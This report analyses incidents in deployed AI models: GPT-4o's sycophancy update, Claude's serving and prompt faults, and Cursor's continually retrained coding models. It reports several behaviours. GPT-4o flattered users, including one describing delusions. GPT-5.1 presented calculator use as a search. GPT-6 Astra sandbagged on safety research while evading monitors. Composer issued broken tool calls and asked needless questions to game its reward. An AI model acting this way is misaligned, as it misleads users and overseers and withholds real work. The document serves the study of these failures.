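|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
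| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

Users complained at once, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more worrying exchange, described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

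Detection latency was three days, from Thursday to Sunday, and response latency was two days, from Sunday to Tuesday. Either figure could be off by as much as a day because OpenAI gave few exact times.

Both figures assume the harm began with the April update, but there were earlier signs. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. After the April release, he wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included one from late March, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the harm began with the March version, detection took about a month. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

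### How many people the update reached

OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Fortune (2025) estimated about 800 million, based on Altman's remark that 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems "a lot". That estimate is probably too high for April, because *ChatGPT reaches 800m weekly active users* (Çıtak, 2025) gives 500 million for the end of March and nearly 700 million for August.

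Exposure also depends on how often people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention hundreds of millions of users a day, so 200 million is a cautious figure. If OpenAI moved users to the new version steadily over one day and back over another, the update received the equivalent of four full days of traffic, or 800 million visits, counting each person once a day.

OpenAI has not published the share of replies that were sycophantic. If 1% of daily visits included a reply that flattered someone who needed an honest answer, the total would be 8 million visits, and at 20% it would be 160 million. The low figure might cover people seeking advice on serious personal matters, and the high one would add many who wanted an opinion on an essay or a business plan. The number of sycophantic replies would be larger, because some people received several in a day.

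Whatever this share was, detecting the fault one day sooner would have prevented a quarter of the exposure, and an instant rollback on Monday would have prevented an eighth.

### How several improvements produced a flatterer

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies for qualities such as being correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

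OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.30 points higher than a flattering one under the original rewards, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.12. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.06, so training makes flattery more likely.

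Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis by OpenAI's teams, who found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. It did not publish figures for how much each change contributed.

### Why the checks passed the update

The offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results were generally good, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI could have had one, since its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

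A separate set of safety evaluations could block a launch. They mainly tested how the model responded to malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack, but OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. A model that praises a foolish plan could pass most of these tests.

OpenAI then gave several candidate versions to small groups of users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test also measured thumbs-up ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could not independently check what the model had learned from those ratings. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether they were right to approve.

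The expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closest to catching the fault. OpenAI says some of them felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but in that case OpenAI had more reason to hesitate than its report suggests.

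OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision was easier to defend at the time. Nobody has published how often such testers object to updates that turn out well, and a company that stopped every release over a vague doubt would make few improvements. OpenAI could still have asked the testers what bothered them and graded a few hundred replies for that quality, which would have been much less trouble than the rollback.

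### Why users' approval is a poor alarm

An operator who watches for a rise in thumbs-down ratings assumes that users dislike whatever harms them. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 1% of replies, and the operator uses the CUSUM described earlier to detect a rise to 2%. If the model becomes more flattering and the thumbs-down rate drops to 0.8%, the running total tends to fall by 0.45 for every 100 replies instead of the usual 0.31, so the alarm is less likely to sound than before the fault.

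The operator could also set an alarm for an unusual drop in thumbs-down ratings. The alarm would reveal a change, but the drop could mean that the model had become either more flattering or more accurate. Someone would have to read the replies, or have software grade them for flattery, to find out which. The automated grader considered earlier could detect a rise in sycophantic replies from 1% to 2% in about an hour.

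Users seemed to like the update in the A/B test, but many complained about it within days. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused on short-term feedback and not on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which may partly explain the difference. Compliments that please someone at first may irritate them when repeated. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, some of whom were deliberately trying absurd ideas on the chatbot. Someone who sincerely believes a delusion may welcome the chatbot's agreement and never report it.

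Public complaints revealed the problem because the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025) that people were discussing GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Subtler flattery could take months to detect.

### A prompt patch, then a partial cure

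OpenAI could change the system prompt without replacing the weights. It did so late on Sunday and said the change mitigated much of the harm. By then the faulty version had handled about three quarters of its total traffic, so even a perfect patch would have reduced total exposure by only about a quarter.

A new prompt doesn't remove what a model has learned. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said prompts are too blunt a tool to reliably control subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. The original prompt may also have been part of the problem. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If so, the new prompt was partly correcting a second fault. It was useful as a stopgap because OpenAI could apply it in hours, while restoring the old version took another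 day of work to keep the service stable.

OpenAI restored the late-March version, called GG internally, which Altman's remark had also covered. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5. The rollback ended the April update's effects in two days, but GG's milder flattery lasted for several months.

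OpenAI also couldn't take back advice that people had already received. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times article doesn't attribute these cases to a particular version of ChatGPT, so they can't be counted as effects of the April update. Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told users, after the rollback, that the replies they received might have raised safety concerns.

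### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions before launch. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Georgetown Law objected in July 2025 that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

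Some of the promised tests had appeared by August. OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances and reported that, in early measurements on live traffic, it had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. When people found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI announced that it was making the model warmer and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement described the changes as subtle but gave no test figures. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement and complains that "Great question!" now appeared in replies where it hadn't before.

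A further update on 3 October dealt with users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance and other problems, and reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, by OpenAI's own measurements. Commercial pressure continued. That month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

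OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a more general check. Staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. Graders then count the failures. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Flattery as common as that of April 2025 would be well above that limit, so the method should detect it if graders check for it.

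The method's record on related behaviour is weaker. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Sycophancy is not a named category, and the closest is emotional reliance. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than with the previous model, but the actual rate was 32.1. The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it could miss attachment that builds over many exchanges.

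### Later traits that training produced

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had two new habits that came from training, one of which was the fondness for goblins described earlier. OpenAI first measured it after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, but the rise did not seem alarming. Staff traced the cause only after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, about four months after GPT-5.1. When the habit reappeared in GPT-5.5, OpenAI again used a prompt as a stopgap, this time in its coding tool Codex. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction and restore the habit, which was still in the weights.

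The other, less harmless habit was a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browsing tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. OpenAI later concluded that replaying old conversations would have revealed the habit before release. Even once the habit was known, its frequency was hard to predict. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2 after release, up from 11.0 with GPT-5.2. They think most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the live one.

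According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two months later, the company reported that the model did worse work on some safety research and that its output did not disclose this. This tendency had grown during reinforcement learning, OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it, and the company had not found the exact cause.

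## Declines in Claude's quality in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI knew which update to withdraw in April 2025 because complaints began when it was released. Anthropic had more trouble finding the causes when users noticed that its Claude models had got worse, first in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Each decline had three separate causes, at least two of which overlapped, and the company took weeks to find them all. The faults were in serving software, settings and prompts. None involved a change to the weights, so freezing the weights would not have prevented them.

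Anthropic explained the 2025 faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and the 2026 faults in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9–18 days |
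| Lower reasoning setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The routing fix took longer to reach everyone than the table shows. By 16 September, it had reached all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud, but not yet Amazon's.

### Three faults in the serving software

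On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and more requests went to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

If traffic was steady, the requests misrouted in the first 24 days amounted to about a fifth of what Sonnet 4 receives in a day. More were misrouted in the last six days if the share of requests affected averaged above 3.2%, which is only a fifth of its peak. A repair on 28 August might therefore have prevented most of the misrouting, even though the fault was already more than three weeks old.

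The routing was also "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next question. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Two colleagues could use the same model on the same day and disagree about whether it had got worse, each correctly describing the answers they had received.

The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A model produces text one piece, or token, at a time, and the error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

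In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an early notice from Anthropic about a fault on the same dates. According to the notice, Opus 4.1, a larger model, gave worse answers for 56.5 hours until Anthropic rolled back a software release. When it wrote the notice, the company was doing the same for Opus 4. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September, five days after Opus 4.1 recovered.

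The compiler fault began with an attempt to fix an older bug. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when it ran on TPUs, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used more precise 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different tokens first. In the 16-bit format, for example, probabilities of 0.4100 and 0.4105 round to the same value.

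In late August 2025, Anthropic released code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

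Rollback worked better here than at Knight Capital because the older code still contained the workaround. Anthropic restored the older code for Haiku 3.5, a small model, on 4 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the fault as resolved on 9 September, but three days later added that it had also affected Opus 3. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back that model's software as a precaution.

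### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and two related products. Customers who reached the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and gave slightly worse results. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and it restored high effort on 7 April. Because Anthropic knew from the start what it had changed, the company spent much of the 34 days deciding whether the change was a mistake, as with Facebook's angry reaction.

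The next fault made Claude forgetful. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. It also caches a processed copy of the conversation to make the next request cheaper and faster. That copy expires if the user is away too long, and the system must then process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this work by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. The repeated clearing also stopped the cache from working. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early, a complaint that had seemed unrelated to the forgetfulness.

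Anthropic added the brevity instruction on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write at length. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required a longer answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no harm. Staff investigating the earlier complaints then removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality with the instruction in place. The drop also appeared on the older Opus 4.6, so the new model could not be the only cause. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

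Outside estimates of the decline vary widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and task completion. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1, which suggests little change. Veracode's figures compare models, though, so they provide little evidence about faults in the software around them.

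### Why detection took weeks

Users noticed both declines before Anthropic could confirm them. In 2025, complaints began in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. A fault that affects few requests barely changes the number of complaints. Suppose 2% of correctly routed requests lead to a complaint and 10% of misrouted ones do. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then raises the complaint rate from 2% to 2.06%, while misrouting 16% raises it to 3.3%.

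Staff also have some reason to be sceptical of complaints that a model has got worse, because, as Willison notes, such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March 2026, but according to Nolan, it at first implied publicly that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that the company was saving computing power. Anthropic denied this and said that it never deliberately makes its models worse.

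Anthropic's evaluations did little to reveal the declines. In 2025 they missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished program would pass a model that made a mistake and corrected it, even though the user would have waited longer. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. In 2026 the tests were too narrow. A 3% drop is easy to miss even with broader tests, because chance alone moves the score on a 500-task test by about two percentage points.

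Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. So engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug, and had to rely on users to notice and report problems. Automated work is less likely to produce such reports. A user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* said that in automated pipelines a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

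Two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from Anthropic's staff. An internal trial of how servers queue messages made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning unintentionally suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version customers used. The bug also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

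The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic called this a corner case, but it was normal use for some customers. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Testers who open a program, give it a task and close it would never see the bug.

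### Which change to undo

When several changes are live at once, an operator can notice a problem without knowing which change to reverse. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change was routine. Reversing it would only have reduced the misrouting to its original level, since the underlying error dated from 5 August. The corrupted output and the compiler fault would also have remained.

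A successful repair can look like a failure for the same reason. Anthropic restored high reasoning effort on 7 April 2026, but people who returned to idle sessions found Claude forgetful for another three days. Anthropic fixed that bug on 10 April and introduced the brevity instruction six days later. Of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, only about six were free of all three faults.

Even people who knew the product well could suspect the wrong change. On 6 April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied to a user whose analysis suggested that Claude's reasoning had shrunk by about 67% by late February. Cherny pointed to two changes:

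- On 9 February, Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to reason.
- On 3 March, by Cherny's dating, it had made medium effort the default, which was too late to explain a decline in February.

Cherny added that another update had hidden Claude's reasoning from the saved transcripts without reducing it, so the user's measurements were probably misleading. The reply did not mention the bug that was discarding reasoning at the time. Anthropic fixed that bug four days later.

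InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool uses. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and study it less beforehand, which is consistent with the faults Anthropic later described. But if several changes reach a customer together, it is hard to separate their effects using that customer's data, even with a large amount of it.

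The halving search described earlier assumes a single fault. If version 3 introduces one fault and version 9 another, a test for any loss of quality leads staff to version 3, and they have to search again after repairing it. Some faults also depend on a combination of changes. According to Anthropic, the brevity instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. With $n$ changes that staff can switch on or off, there are $2^n$ combinations, or eight for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

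Anthropic's searches were easier because each model's weights were fixed. Continual learning would remove that advantage. A system that updated every five hours would release 72 checkpoints in the 15 days that the caching bug lasted. The surrounding software would be changing too. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists Claude Code releases on both 17 and 18 April 2026, and the version number advanced by 15 between the fixes of 10 and 20 April. Changes would then routinely overlap, and almost any complaint would have dozens of possible causes.

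Anthropic's staff could measure the effect of one line of a prompt by deleting it. The operator of a system that keeps learning can't remove Tuesday's training from Friday's checkpoint in the same way, because the later updates started from weights that Tuesday's training had changed.

The operator could at least find out whether the fault was in the weights by testing an old and a new checkpoint, each with the old and the new software. If the new checkpoint fails with both versions of the software, the weights are the likely cause. If both checkpoints fail only with the new software, the likely cause is the software. If only the new checkpoint with the new software fails, the cause is probably an interaction between them. Freezing the weights during the search would prevent further updates from adding possible causes, even if the weights turn out not to be at fault.

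### Soak periods and other remedies

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for out-of-place characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient calculation. It also promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on live systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. Six months later, its evaluations still failed at first to reproduce the problems in Claude Code. A check of the serving software could easily miss those problems because they depended on the product's own settings, prompts and handling of long sessions.

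The 2026 remedies dealt with these more directly. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as customers, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also improved its automated code review after finding that Opus 4.7 could detect the caching bug when given enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 could not. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew that the code contained a bug, and it did not report how often the reviewer flags sound code.

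An operator also has to check that a withdrawn change is gone. InfoQ reports that one user found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic announced that it had removed its word limits. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which differs from those limits, so it may have belonged to another instruction.

Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less intelligent. A soak period is the minimum time a new version must run under observation before wider release. In a gradual rollout, the operator increases the number of users in stages. Anthropic did not say how long the soak periods would last or how many users each stage would include.

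If Anthropic had given the caching change to 5% of users and still taken 15 days to find the bug, exposure would have been 95% lower. Detection might have taken longer, because a smaller group produces fewer complaints. But staff could have identified the cause more easily by comparing that group with everyone else on the same days. If an operator assigns users to several such trials randomly and independently, it can estimate the effect of each change even when the trials overlap.

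Delaying a full release helps only if someone measures the right thing in the meantime. Anthropic was already trying new versions on small groups in 2025, but these trials did not catch the faults. The brevity instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, and a wider set of tests then exposed the problem within four days of release. Even a one-day soak might have caught the caching bug if the group had included people who leave sessions open and the unrelated display change had not hidden the bug from them.

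Soak periods are difficult to combine with rapid retraining. If every checkpoint had to run for a week and a new one appeared every five hours, about 34 would be in testing at once. Giving each to a separate 5% of users would require 170% of the users. The operator could use smaller groups, which would delay detection, or test fewer checkpoints. Testing one at a time would lengthen the update interval from five hours to seven days.

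## Cursor's coding models, retrained on live use every few hours

Cursor has trained two of its models on live use. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself. At the time Cursor described them, both received new weights several times a day. Continual learning caused some of the faults Cursor reported in Composer, but it did not cause the faults at Knight Capital and Anthropic. Cursor has not said how long it took to notice the faults in Composer.

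### Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays its suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Too many wrong suggestions are distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trained the model to make fewer of them. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting version to September 2025.

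GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, had used a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that it scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

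$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The same method works for any threshold $t$, with rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$, such as 0.85 and −0.15 for a 15% threshold.

Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code. Under the simplified reward, an accepted closing bracket gets the same reward as an accepted function, so the model could score well by suggesting almost nothing but closing brackets.

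Tab's training method, called policy gradient, explains why Cursor updates it so often. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the model takes action $a$ when the code is in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ for the reward. The direction in which to change the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

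where $J$ is the average reward. Each update makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The average must cover actions chosen by the current weights, which engineers call on-policy data. After an update, the old suggestions come from a different model, so Cursor has to deploy the new one to collect fresh data.

Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. That allows 12 to 16 updates a day, each based on at most 25 to 33 million requests. A fault that took three days to detect would span 36 to 48 checkpoints.

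The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing fewer bad ones. If programmers had previously accepted a quarter of suggestions, for example, rejections fell by about 28%.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor extended the approach to Composer in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, each cycle takes about five hours:

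1. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through an evaluation gate, which includes CursorBench, the company's own coding benchmark.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and begins collecting again.

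Developers usually train coding agents on simulated projects instead. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite well, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is harder to reproduce. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes detect that its environment is fake and will then try tricks to earn a higher reward. Training on real use avoids both problems.

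In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not report the starting rates or the number of updates behind these gains. Part of the training reward comes from the model's edits, so the share of edits kept may overlap with what training was optimising. The test of GPT-4o's April 2025 update had a similar weakness. Users liked that update, but OpenAI should not have released it.

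The evaluation gate is a more independent check, but it has to work about 34 times a week. If it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, it can miss the slow decline described earlier.

Benchmarks can also leak into training. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its announcement of a later model, that the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. A gate that relies on such a test could pass a checkpoint that has become worse at unfamiliar work. Cursor reported the leak only for Grok 4.5. It removed the codebase from the training data for future models and began a larger revision of the benchmark.

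### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, short instructions that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

Suppose that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, and that Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Broken calls were discarded from the training data, so they didn't change the weights directly. But each failed attempt makes the actions in it less likely, and since probabilities must add up to one, other actions become more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative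 examples. Here, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average for a real attempt. The company did not say how it found the problem.

*Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026) describes a similar loophole found by a model trained elsewhere. The training run discarded any attempt in which the model ran out of time, so on hard problems the model could avoid a score of zero by issuing many slow tool calls in quick succession until time ran out. In another run, network faults made about 10% of tool calls fail, and the model's responses became shorter although nothing in the reward favoured short ones. At that failure rate, five calls have a 59% chance of all succeeding and ten calls only 35%, so shorter attempts would do better if a single failed call spoils an attempt.

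Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This reward hack was harder to recognise than the other one, since programmers want an agent to ask what they mean when a request is ambiguous. With the rewards in the example above, and 0 for a question, Composer would do best to edit only when its chance of success exceeded 50%.

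Tab's 25% threshold follows from the same arithmetic, but that threshold is intended, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. Someone who has asked an agent to repair a program gains little from repeated questions. Composer's reward never penalised further questions, and Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had left this uncorrected. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but did not publish the new formula. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each question, for example, would lower the threshold for editing in the example above from 50% to 35%.

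Cursor gave no start or end date for either hack, so outsiders can't calculate its detection latency or exposure. If Cursor took a week to notice the falling editing rate, Composer could have gone through about 34 updates in that time. The company also didn't mention restoring an earlier checkpoint. After the reward is corrected, the learned habit stays in the weights until further training removes it, which may take more than one cycle.

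### The case for fast updating

Cursor concedes that training on live use gives a model more ways to cheat, because it can exploit flaws in how software collects the data, converts them into signals and calculates the reward. But the company argues that cheating is harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing else shows that the score is wrong. Real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

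The two published hacks support this only weakly. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but the training software discarded those examples, so users' reactions never counted against the behaviour. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring the model's editing rate, and did not mention any complaints. In both cases, engineers had to identify and fix a flaw in the reward.

The argument is stronger for faults that users notice at once, because Cursor has so much traffic. Suppose one Tab request in ten produces a suggestion, and programmers judge 40 million suggestions a day. A drop in acceptance from 25% to 24% would then take about 80,000 suggestions, or three minutes of traffic, to detect, according to the simple formula for detection delay given earlier with one false alarm allowed per 100 days. A real alarm would need longer, because acceptance also varies with the time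 of day and the kind of work, but it could still sound before the next checkpoint was ready.

A short cycle also lets Cursor fix problems quickly. The company could correct a reward in the morning and deploy a model trained on it the same day, whereas OpenAI's fix for the goblin habit came too late for its next model.

Whether this reduces harm overall depends on how many faults the extra updates introduce. Suppose one developer releases a model once a month, another updates its model every five hours, or 144 times a month, and both take three days to detect a serious fault. If the slower developer can repair a fault only in its next release, the fault lasts 30 days. With a 10% chance of a serious fault in each release, that averages three faulty days a month. The faster developer can ship a repair five hours after detection. It averages fewer faulty days as long as fewer than about one in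 150 of its updates introduces a serious fault.

But the slower developer can usually restore its previous version. If that takes a day, each fault lasts four days and the average falls to 0.4 faulty days a month. The faster developer then has fewer faulty days only if fewer than one in about 1,150 of its updates goes wrong. The comparison also favours the faster developer because it assumes that its engineers understand the fault at once and that one update removes it.

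### When users reward the fault

Cursor's argument that increasing the reward improves the model depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, as its engineers openly state. Meta tested a chatbot whose reward did not quite capture this. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a Llama model to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to the chatbot's replies. Because users attach hearts to about 0.1% of replies, the researchers trained a separate reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

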